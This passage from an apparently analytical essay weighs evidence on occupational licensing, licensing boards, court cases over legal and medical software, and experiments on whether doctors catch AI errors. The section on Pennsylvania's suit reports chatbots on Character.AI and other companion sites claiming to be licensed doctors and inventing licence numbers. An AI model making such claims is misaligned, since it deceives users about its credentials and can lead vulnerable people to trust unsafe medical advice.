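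By this measure, the licences studied reduced an occupation's surplus by 12% on average. Surplus is the value that workers and customers get from the occupation beyond what it costs them. Customers valued the improvement in service at $80 for every $100 that licensing added to prices. Workers recovered $60 in higher wages for every $100 they spent on the required training. Workers bore 70% of the total loss and customers the rest.

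Workers can lose from rules that their own associations demanded because those who enter the occupation later must pay for the new training in full. People already in the occupation when the law passes are often exempt, so they can collect the higher wage without paying for the training.

The 12% figure should not be applied to doctors, because every state licenses them and there is no unlicensed state to compare. Carollo and colleagues note that Kleiner and Soltas found more favourable effects in occupations that most states license. The method also measures quality by what customers will pay for it. Patients who cannot tell a careful doctor from a careless one will not pay more for the careful one, so the method can miss differences in quality that save lives.

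Price studies have the same limitation. According to Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*, researchers have found that licensing raises prices by 3 to 13%, but this leaves patients worse off only if what they get in return is worth less than the increase.

In medicine, the number of doctors may matter more than the premium on each visit. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), quotes figures from economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson. Between 1980 and 2025 the US population grew by 50%, but first-year places in MD-granting medical schools grew by only 34%. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The first comparison leaves out doctors who trained at osteopathic schools or abroad, but the second includes them.

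When doctors are scarce, an AI tool that works without a doctor is more valuable to patients. Requiring doctors to sign off on its output is also a greater burden, because each review takes up some of their limited time.

### Whether the work gets better

Customers hiring someone to work on their homes seem to care little about licences. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large website where people request such work and professionals offer to do it. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the builders' magazine JLC. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to a verified licence. Where state rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

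The study is fairly strong evidence that stricter licensing does not improve the things customers notice, such as whether a plumber came on time and left the kitchen clean. It is weak evidence about the dangers that licensing is supposed to prevent, because ratings are much less likely to reflect problems like a wiring fault that starts a fire six years later.

Studies with more objective measures have often found no improvement either. Kleiner and Kudrle compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits who had grown up under strict and lenient rules for dentists. They found no difference in dental health, but some evidence that strict rules raised prices. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C*, a table of earlier research, lists a New York study in which teachers' certification had no effect on pupils' test scores, and a study of estate agents in which licensing had a positive effect on consumer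 complaints. IZA World of Labor's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that there is little evidence that licensing improves quality, health or safety in developed countries.

Two studies of nurses come closest to testing a sign-off requirement. Markowitz and colleagues found that making certified nurse-midwives work under a doctor's supervision had no detectable effect on birth weight, length of pregnancy or injuries to babies, but increased the likelihood of a caesarean. Kleiner and colleagues found that barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs made no difference to infant mortality and raised the price of children's check-ups.

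The finding on infant deaths is weak evidence, because few such deaths can depend on who prescribes controlled drugs. The midwife study measured more relevant outcomes and gives some reason to doubt that supervision always makes care safer. But these nurses were already qualified, so a supervising doctor may have had few mistakes to catch. A new AI tool could make many more mistakes for a reviewer to find.

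The best evidence of a benefit comes from childbirth a century ago. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require licences for midwives, whom most states had left unregulated. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared maternal deaths before and after these laws with deaths in other states. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(M) = βL + state effect + year effect + controls

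where M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year, and L is 1 if the state required midwives to have a licence and 0 if it did not. The state effect removes lasting differences between states. The year effect removes national changes, such as the spread of sulfa drugs in 1937.

The first estimate of β was −0.076, which means 7.3% fewer deaths (e^(−0.076) ≈ 0.927), or about 47 fewer per 100,000 births at the average rate of the time. If midwives attended 40% of births and the laws did not change that share, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%. Adding controls for the population, other health policies, water and milk quality, and each state's own trend hardly changed the estimate. With all of these included, a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 3% to 12%.

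To test whether the midwife laws had simply coincided with better hygiene generally, Anderson and colleagues checked deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth, and found no link with the laws. Childbirth suited this kind of study because a single midwife or doctor usually attended each birth at home. In a modern hospital, it would be hard to separate the effect of one person's licence from the effect of everyone else's work.

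The doctors who campaigned for these laws competed with midwives, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infections from other patients. The doctors did badly on the third of the five tests, whether a gatekeeper holds its own members to the same standard. The laws they promoted still appear to have saved lives.

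### The size of the hidden risk

These results can all be right if the hidden risk differs between services. Suppose licensing prevents 7% of serious harms in every occupation and adds 5% to prices. The invented figures below show what each customer would pay and get.

| Service | Added price | Chance of a serious hidden harm | Cost of the harm | Harm prevented per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
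| House painting | $50 | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | 1 cent |
| Electrical repair | $100 | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 | $14 |
| A procedure as deadly as childbirth before 1940 | $250 | 1 in 150 | $5 million | $2,333 |

The same licence is worth its price for the deadly procedure but not for painting. For electrical repairs, it would have to prevent half of all serious faults to be worth it. A researcher relying on customer ratings would have trouble telling whether it does, because only one customer in a thousand has a dangerous repair, and that customer may not find out for years.

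The effect of licensing also depends on the rules already in place. Anderson and colleagues stress that the midwife laws introduced licensing into an unregulated market, whereas most modern studies examine changes to existing rules. A first requirement to wash hands may prevent far more deaths than a tenth hour of continuing education. On this reasoning, a first safety check on a mental health chatbot that no regulator has reviewed could do more good than an extra signature on X-ray-reading software that the FDA has already examined.

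### Close union elections

In *Do unions affect innovation?*, Bradley, Kim and Tian compared firms where a union narrowly won an election with firms where it narrowly lost. They found that a union victory reduced the number of patents by 8.7% and their quality by 12.5% three years after the election. They suggest this happened because firms cut research spending, inventors became less productive, and some of the most innovative inventors left. Firms also moved innovative work away from states where unions had won.

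Zhang's *Managerial incentives and earnings management* uses the same design but finds that firms reported higher discretionary expenses after a narrow union win, especially on research and development. Zhang attributes this to managers wanting profits to look smaller when they bargained with workers. Reported research spending is therefore a doubtful measure of how much research a firm does. Patents are harder to inflate for this purpose, so Zhang's result casts more doubt on Bradley and colleagues' explanation for the fall in patents than on the fall itself.

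Different methods can give different estimates of the same outcome. Lee and Mas, in *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms*, matched union elections from 1961 to 1999 to share prices. When they followed firms over time, a union victory cost shareholders at least $40,500 per unionised worker. When they compared narrow wins with narrow losses, the cost was close to zero. A likely reason is that a union with 51% support has less bargaining power than one with 80%. If so, studies of close elections understate the effect of a strong union.

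Wang and Young (2022) studied elections from 1981 to 2005, including the larger union victories, and found that unionisation reduced a workplace's employment and its chance of survival, particularly in manufacturing and other blue-collar sectors. They suspect that much of this comes from employers who oppose unions and can avoid dealing with new ones. If so, the same vote would do less damage at a hospital that can't move its patients elsewhere than at a company with a second factory.

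Results from American union elections may also be a poor guide to other countries. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018) reports that unionised Italian firms were more likely to file patents than their non-union competitors. This is only a correlation, and unions may find innovative firms easier to organise. German law gives employees of larger companies seats on the supervisory board, which lets them influence an investment before management commits to it. Their position is very different from that of an American union that has just won a bitter election.

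Patents measure invention, but gatekeepers mostly affect whether people use others' inventions. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays usually patents nothing. The New York newspapers also patented nothing when their printers kept typesetting computers out, so a study of the newspapers' patents would have missed one of the clearest cases of a union delaying a technology.

### Measuring the adoption of AI

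There is little direct evidence on whether licensed or unionised occupations adopt AI more slowly than others. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that licensing may make it harder for workers whom AI displaces to move into growing occupations. That could be true however quickly licensed occupations adopt AI, so it isn't evidence about whether licensing slows adoption.

Comparing AI use across occupations would not show whether licensing reduces it. Nurses always need a licence and programmers rarely do, but programmers also spend the day at a computer producing text that a machine can check, so nurses would probably use AI less even if nobody licensed them. Surveys may also undercount AI use where a rule or an employer forbids it, because professionals who use it anyway have a reason not to report it.

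Since every state licenses doctors, lawyers and public-school teachers, researchers can't compare them with unlicensed colleagues in the next state. They could instead study narrower rules that vary between states, such as whether a nurse needs a doctor's approval to act on a program's advice. If one state dropped that requirement, researchers could track use of the program and the number of patients it harmed, both there and in neighbouring states.

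Such a study has to measure harm to patients, because slower adoption could be good or bad. If gatekeepers stop 87 of every 1,000 new tools, the number adopted falls by 8.7% whether all 87 were safe or ten of them would have killed people. An average effect on wages is ambiguous in the same way, since a licence can raise pay by keeping out either dangerous practitioners or cheap ones. To find out whether a particular tool was dangerous, researchers have to count its errors in a place that allowed it and compare them with the errors of whatever patients would otherwise have used.

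## What licensing boards and courts have done

Licensing boards cannot pursue every case, so the cases they choose indicate their priorities. Courts and legislatures have sometimes overruled those choices, particularly when a board or bar tried to stop a cheaper competitor.

### Outsiders and insiders in Tennessee

The most detailed account is Allensworth's *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She spent four years following Tennessee's licensing boards, attended hundreds of hours of meetings, interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, and requested public records from several states.

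She found that Tennessee's board for alarm-system contractors was ten times more likely to act on an allegation of unlicensed practice than on a complaint about quality or safety. Part of that gap may exist because unlicensed practice is easier to prove. A board can check a register for a licence, but it needs an inspection and an expert to show that an alarm was badly installed.

Difficulty of proof explains less in medicine. A Cato Institute review of the book reports that even when Tennessee's medical board had evidence of sexual misconduct, it let two-thirds of the doctors keep their licences. The share was similar for fraud and reckless prescribing. At the first meeting Allensworth attended, the board gave a licence back to a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. It spent most of the hearing on how to make him work with a chaperone without his patients learning why. Allensworth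 thinks the physicians saw a colleague who had lost his way. She doesn't call this corruption, because nobody on the board knew him.

Boards say they don't know which professionals are dangerous and don't have the money to find out. Most wait for complaints, and Allensworth agrees that they lack the resources to investigate serious cases. But she told Freakonomics Radio that after federal agents arrested some 30 Tennessee professionals in one day for dealing opioids, the boards had a list of names and still took no action at meeting after meeting. Officials explained that licence hearings could interfere with the defendants' right not to incriminate themselves, and that a trial or plea would produce better information. Some caution was fair because the defendants had not been convicted, but the boards could have issued emergency suspensions without anyone's testimony.

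The profession is also partly responsible for the shortage of money. Licence fees pay for the investigators, and Allensworth says that doctors on the board want to keep fees low for other doctors.

Tennessee doesn't seem to be an extreme case. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025) cites a newspaper investigation that ranked the state 30th of 51 jurisdictions for protecting patients from abusive doctors. It also cites a study of nurses whose sexual misconduct had led to malpractice payments, which found that state boards had not disciplined almost half of them.

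Their references also include a report by Louisiana's auditor, who criticised the state's massage board for doing too little to find unlicensed businesses, so boards do not always pursue outsiders. Another reference compared three professions and found that lawyers often received harsher punishments than doctors or accountants for misconduct in their professional work. Lawyers control their own discipline at least as tightly as doctors do, so control by practitioners cannot fully explain why medical boards are lenient.

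Allensworth and Gallagher hand-coded disciplinary decisions from one US state and the United Kingdom to see whether a different design would change the results. British panels usually have three paid members, typically including a doctor and a lawyer, and follow written guidance on penalties. They struck off far more of the doctors who overprescribed or had inappropriate sex with patients than the US state did. Allensworth calls the comparison "apples and oranges" because Britain has a national health service. The British cases that reached a hearing may also have been more serious.

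In her account, boards apply two standards. Doctors oppose letting nurse practitioners work without supervision on the grounds that patients deserve the best possible care, but when a bad doctor might lose a licence, the argument is that any doctor is better than none. In Louisiana, 80% of the physicians working in prisons had a history of major discipline. An AI company asking for permission to treat patients would presumably have to meet the stricter standard.

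This record is a particular problem for sign-off requirements because they rely on medical boards to discipline doctors who carelessly approve a machine's output. Boards have done worse at discipline than at any of their other duties.

### Teeth whitening and antitrust law

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s and charged substantial fees. By 2003, non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw publishes in full, describes what happened next.

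Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the eight seats on the state dental board. Of the ten people who served during the dispute, eight had earned substantial fees from teeth whitening. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and neither its hygienist nor its consumer member took part. Starting in 2006, it sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, many warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also advised shopping malls to consider evicting whitening kiosks. The dentists' unlicensed competitors left the market, although the state's dental law did not mention whitening and no judge or elected official had decided that it was dentistry.

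The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, brought a case against the board in 2010. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board does badly on the first and fifth of the five tests, because the complaints it acted on were mainly about revenue and most of its members sold the same service.

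The board's main defence was that antitrust law did not apply to it. Federal law does not stop a state from restricting competition as a matter of its own policy, and the board claimed this immunity as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. When people active in an occupation control its board, the board is immune only if it meets two conditions:

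- The state has clearly adopted the restriction on competition as its policy.
- The state actively supervises the board. An official who does not work in that market must review the substance of the decision and be able to veto or change it. A power that nobody uses is not enough.

Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the dental board was plainly a state agency. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before Congress passed the first antitrust law in 1890. He asked how many practitioners amount to control, and whether an orthodontist who never whitens teeth competes in the whitening market. He also pointed out that an industry can capture a regulator in many ways, so he found it odd to look only at the members' jobs. Allensworth describes how the drug company Purdue Pharma influenced standards for prescribing opioids. A large AI developer could similarly offer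 money and advice to a board, even one with no practitioners on it.

Under the majority's rule, a board's antitrust immunity depends on who makes a decision, not on whether the decision is right. Suppose a company sells an app that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous, and a medical board run by doctors wants to stop it. If the board sends threatening letters, it risks an antitrust case. The company would still have to prove that the board had restrained trade unreasonably, and good evidence that the app missed melanomas would help the board. The board could instead ask a court for an injunction, and a judge would decide whether the app practises medicine. It could also write a formal rule and submit it to a state official for approval. If the official reviews the rule properly and approves it, the board may be immune even if the app is safe.

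Regulators worried that the litigation would make boards timid. *Antitrust Court Battles in North Carolina Have Significant Implications*, an article in a journal for medical regulators, warned after an earlier appeal ruling that the litigation could "paralyze" boards. The appeals court had hinted that a board might be safe from antitrust liability if a governor or legislature chose its members. The Supreme Court's test gives such boards less assurance, because a doctor appointed by the governor is still a practicing doctor. The Supreme Court ruling poses little risk to boards that only advise, such as Utah's medical board, because someone else makes the decision.

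Within about two months of the ruling, Teladoc, a technology company that offers medical consultations by phone and video, used it to sue the Texas Medical Board over a rule that generally required a doctor to see a patient in person before prescribing. The American Bar Association's *North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*, a list of documents from the case and its successors, records that a federal court temporarily halted the board's action a month later and then refused to dismiss the suit. The board appealed, and the American Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards filed briefs. Teladoc dropped the case after Texas changed its telemedicine law in 2017. The board had to defend the rule for two years, and the courts never decided whether it broke antitrust law.

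### Software that writes legal documents

Lawyers' organisations challenged software long before chatbots existed. Quicken Family Lawyer, a 1990s program, supplied wills and other legal forms with instructions for completing them. The official committee that enforced Texas's ban on unauthorised legal practice sued the publisher. Six of the committee's nine members were lawyers, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that selling the program was practising law and banned its sale throughout the state.

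Legislators considered a bill to exempt such products. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters said there were no documented consumer complaints about self-help legal materials, whereas complaints against lawyers were common. Opponents replied that the client of an incompetent lawyer could turn to the State Bar or the courts, while the user of a bad program had no such remedy. They also doubted that products written for the whole country would reflect Texas law.

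The lack of complaints was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a mistake in a will usually comes to light after the person who made it has died, and the heirs may never learn that a program caused it. But the committee was asking for a complete ban without having shown any harm.

The Texas legislature exempted software that "clearly and conspicuously" tells users that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit threw out the ban in June 1999, five months after the trial judge's ruling, in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*. The version of the exemption that legislators first considered also covered websites, and the final wording includes "computer software, or similar products". A company that sells an AI legal assistant in Texas could plausibly rely on the same warning, although legislators designed it for packaged legal forms.

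LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal documents from a customer's answers, had a longer dispute with the North Carolina State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers. The bar ordered it to stop in 2008 but took no further action. LegalZoom sued in 2011, and the bar filed a counterclaim. LawNext (2014) reported that the judge had refused to rule for the company at that stage. In June 2015 LegalZoom also sued in federal court, relying on the dental ruling and seeking $10.5 million in antitrust damages, according to the ABA Journal's *LegalZoom resolves $10.5M antitrust suit against North Carolina State Bar*.

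Four months later the two sides settled. Bloomberg BNA suggested that the bar had faced the prospect of losing some or all of its regulatory power. The timing fits that explanation, although LegalZoom had also won a case on the merits in another state by then. The North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015) lists what the company agreed to:

- A lawyer licensed in North Carolina reviews every blank template, including each part that might appear in a finished document.
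- Customers can see the template or the completed document before they pay.
- The website tells them that a form does not replace a lawyer, and gives the company's legal name and address.
- The company does not disclaim liability, limit damages or make customers sue in another state.

These conditions were supposed to last for two years or until the legislature redefined the practice of law, whichever came first. LegalZoom (2015) announced that the conditions required no material change to its business. In the *North Carolina Lawyer* magazine article *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action*, Rawlings (2016) reported that the bar had obtained the consumer protections it wanted. Both accounts may be accurate, because the agreement obliges LegalZoom to "continue" these practices, which implies that it had already adopted them. If so, the bar could perhaps have obtained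 these terms much earlier in the seven-year conflict.

The liability terms would suit an AI product just as well, since they give an injured customer somebody to sue. Template review would not suit a chatbot, which composes a new document for every customer. A lawyer could check each of LegalZoom's fixed forms once, but would have to read every document a chatbot wrote or settle for a sample.

In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The case avoided the question of what counts as practising law. This approach requires proof of quality but leaves the product on the market, and the FTC has no legal fees to protect. However, it depends on what a company advertises, so one that promises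 nothing can sell equally bad advice.

In 2024 the South Korean law firm Daeryook Aju offered the public a free chatbot that answered legal questions. The Korean Bar Association, which can discipline its members, began proceedings against the firm, and the firm suspended the service that October. The bar's action looks better on the fifth test than the North Carolina dentists' conduct, because the bar objected to a tool that lawyers owned. But a free service could still take clients from other lawyers. Koreans could go on asking ChatGPT the same questions, and the bar had no power to discipline OpenAI.

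In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer was her opponent and had to pay lawyers to answer the documents she filed. Neither a bar nor the woman herself brought the case. Even good legal advice can impose that cost on an opponent, so the insurer's expense alone does not show that ChatGPT gave her bad advice.

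### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania has applied its medical licensing law to a chatbot on Character.AI, a website where more than 20 million monthly users talk to AI characters that other users have created. The Pennsylvania Department of State filed its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) on 1 May on behalf of the state's medical board. The petition describes how an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

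The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot, Emilie, raised the possibility of depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess his need for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

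The state did not need a new law to sue. *No AI Law, No Problem*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, points out that the suit relies entirely on the decades-old Medical Practice Act, which forbids unlicensed people to practise medicine or present themselves as doctors. The state doesn't have to show that anybody was hurt. A false licence number may be enough, whereas dozens of other disputes over AI in medicine depend on error rates.

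Character Technologies, the company behind the website, had not been found liable when Duane Morris wrote about the case. It has a possible defence because, as Dechert, another law firm, notes, a user created Emilie. The state therefore has to persuade the court that the company itself held Emilie out as a doctor. The company cannot easily review the more than 18 million characters on the site, but it could program the underlying model never to claim to have a licence.

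White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's investigation on popular companion and role-playing sites. Chatbots on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test, so their developers seem to have prevented such claims. The test shows that false claims are easy to obtain, but it did not measure how many people believe them. The Replika character at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider, and it gave a number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who has told a chatbot that it is a doctor is less likely to be fooled than one who finds Emilie through a search.

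Governor Shapiro's administration called the case the first of its kind brought by a governor. The suit came out of a 12-member task force in the department that oversees licensing. Kentucky had sued the same company in January (Fortune, 2026). Both states sued rather than leave the matter to a board of practitioners that waits for complaints, and the Pennsylvania investigator searched for evidence himself.

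A victory for Pennsylvania might change less than the publicity suggests, because most of the allegations concern Character.AI's chatbots claiming a doctor's title and a licence number. If the chatbots stopped claiming to be doctors but discussed depression in the same way, the state would need to argue that the conversation itself was medical practice. Some legislatures have gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots outright, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists these states.

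### When advice is protected speech

Lawyers and therapists work mainly with words, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech. In 1999, supporters of the Texas software bill argued that banning legal software was no different from banning a book. The legislature changed the law, so no appeals court had to rule on that argument.

Upsolve, a New York non-profit, has made a similar argument in *Upsolve v. James*. It wanted to train non-lawyers to give people sued over debts free advice on filling in a one-page form provided by the state's courts. New York's ban on the unauthorised practice of law prevented this, but in 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the ban against the programme. In September 2025 an appeals court set that order aside and sent the case back to the trial judge. It accepted that the ban restricted speech,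 but held that the ban applied whatever the adviser wanted to say, so the state had to meet only a moderately demanding standard to justify it.

Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of patients under 18. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, a licensed counsellor who treated patients only by talking with them challenged the law, and the Supreme Court ruled for her in March 2026. The Court held that the law, as applied to what she said to patients, favoured one viewpoint over another, and that the lower courts should have examined it much more strictly.

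*Chiles* did not strike down rules that restrict who can speak, such as a rule that only licensed people may give legal advice. Courts are more likely to strike down a rule that forbids a therapist, or a therapy program, to express a particular view. A medical board would therefore probably find it harder to defend a rule controlling which treatments a chatbot recommends than a rule requiring the chatbot's maker to get approval first.

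All this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech, which is unsettled. A mother sued Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the case. The judge refused to dismiss it and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE. The National Constitution Center reports that the two sides also disagreed over an old case in which a court doubted that a talking cat had any right to free speech. The mother argued that words count as speech only if a human speaker intends to communicate something, and the company called the comparison with the cat misplaced.

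The cat case offers little guidance, because people also have a right to receive information, and a court could protect a chatbot's users without deciding that the chatbot has rights. Pennsylvania's claim about the false licence number is less open to a free-speech challenge than most. States can usually punish people for lying about their credentials, and an order against such lies would leave users free to ask about their symptoms.

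### Cases that never reach a record

Court records understate how often licensing laws stop a product, because the disputes above were recorded only when somebody fought back or investigated. Many of the teeth whiteners closed without a fight, and the Supreme Court observed that North Carolina's officials may not even have known that the board was driving them out. A start-up that doesn't launch a diagnostic app because its lawyer advises against it leaves even less evidence, since it never receives a letter. We also can't tell from court records whether the missing products were any good.

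The cases that do appear are also an unusual selection. Supporters of the Texas bill complained that the committee pursued only the best-known publishers because there were far too many legal programs and websites to police. Those publishers can afford to resist, and may well sell better products than lesser-known ones. Researchers can also learn little about quality from settlements. LegalZoom's agreement with the bar, for example, contains no findings of fact and no admission by either side.

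The records also leave out harm that nobody reports. The Cato Institute's review lists reasons why people do not report a bad professional: they fail to recognise the mistake, expect to lose, or fear retaliation and embarrassment. Some were complicit, such as patients who wanted the opioids. Most of these reasons also apply to chatbot users, who may not know that a licensing board would be interested. Suppose doctors and a chatbot each seriously mislead 200 patients in a state. If 10% of the doctors' patients complain and 1% of the chatbot's users do, the board receives 20 complaints about doctors and two about the chatbot, although the harm is the same.

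People who are badly hurt may go to court instead. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that dangerous advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Few people with smaller injuries will pay for a lawsuit. Pennsylvania now takes reports about chatbots through an online form, a hotline and an email address, but the number of reports will depend on how many residents know about these options. To estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful advice, investigators would need to examine a random sample of its conversations, including those with satisfied users.

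## Experiments on whether a licensed reviewer catches the machine's errors

When gatekeepers accept AI at all, they most often ask that a person sign off on its work, and some laws and contracts already require this. Sign-off works as a safety check only if the reviewer notices the machine's errors. The fear of losing a licence may not keep reviewers alert, because medical boards are poor at disciplining careless doctors. Researchers have tested reviewers more directly by showing them wrong answers and counting how many they accept.

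### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI tool errs in 20 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves four, and one who catches 30% leaves 14. But the reviewer also sees the 980 correct answers and will sometimes overrule one of them. If N is the number of cases, E the number the tool gets wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of right answers that she replaces with wrong ones, then the number of errors left is

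E(1 − c) + (N − E)o

| Errors caught (c) | Right answers overruled (o) | Errors left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | No reviewer | 20 |
| 80% | 0% | 4 |
| 80% | 1% | 14 |
| 80% | 2% | 24 |
| 30% | 0% | 14 |
| 30% | 1% | 24 |

In two of these rows, patients would be safer without the reviewer. A more accurate tool is also harder to improve on. If the tool errs in only two of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors does more harm than good once she overrules two of the 998 right answers.

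Agreement rates between doctors and an AI, such as those from Utah's prescribing trial, are a poor measure of the share of the AI's errors that doctors catch. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time, and one who never looked at the cases would agree 100% of the time.

### Planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency of a human reviewer to accept a machine's wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment on it. In that 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to use the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

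| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, c. At these rates, a very experienced radiologist would miss about 11 of the 20 errors in the example above, and an inexperienced one would miss 16. The gap between the columns may overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice could have raised the figures in the middle column.

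Five radiology societies cite this result in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, and accept that automation bias can weaken a reader's ability to oversee the software.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers offered half of the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

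Doctors offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The 76.1% figure averages three cases with planted errors and three without. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the second group got only about 62% of the other cases right. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

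A study of patient messages comes closer to routine sign-off. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before sending it. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. That implies a catch rate of roughly 25 to 35%, about the same as the weaker reviewer's in the invented example.

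A reviewer who reads the image correctly may still act on the machine's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging saw wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly despite this, they changed the patient's care plan to follow the wrong estimate. A rule that requires a doctor to approve the reading could miss this error, because it occurs afterward, in the care plan.

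Developers often try to help reviewers by having the AI cite its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and citations from CORA, an AI assistant, and could revise her own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

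The citations helped when CORA was right and did harm when it was wrong. Doctors who had already written down the right answer resisted a wrong one from CORA 92% of the time when none of its citations seemed to support that wrong answer, but only 35% of the time when at least one did. The figures rest on just 48 decisions, but the difference is large.

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its results did not improve their performance on average, because they gave those results too little weight.

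### How realistic the experiments are

Researchers planted errors in 30% of the later mammograms, half of the Pakistani cases and 22% of the message drafts, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In practice, reviewers see long runs of correct answers, which could make them less watchful than these experiments suggest. Dratsch and colleagues needed only ten correct suggestions to establish trust, and a good tool may produce hundreds in a row.

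On the other hand, doctors may be less careful with invented patients, since nobody gets hurt if they make a mistake. In a clinic, they can also examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying, but the notes would also look alike if they had ignored the chatbot.

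### The Swedish mammography trial

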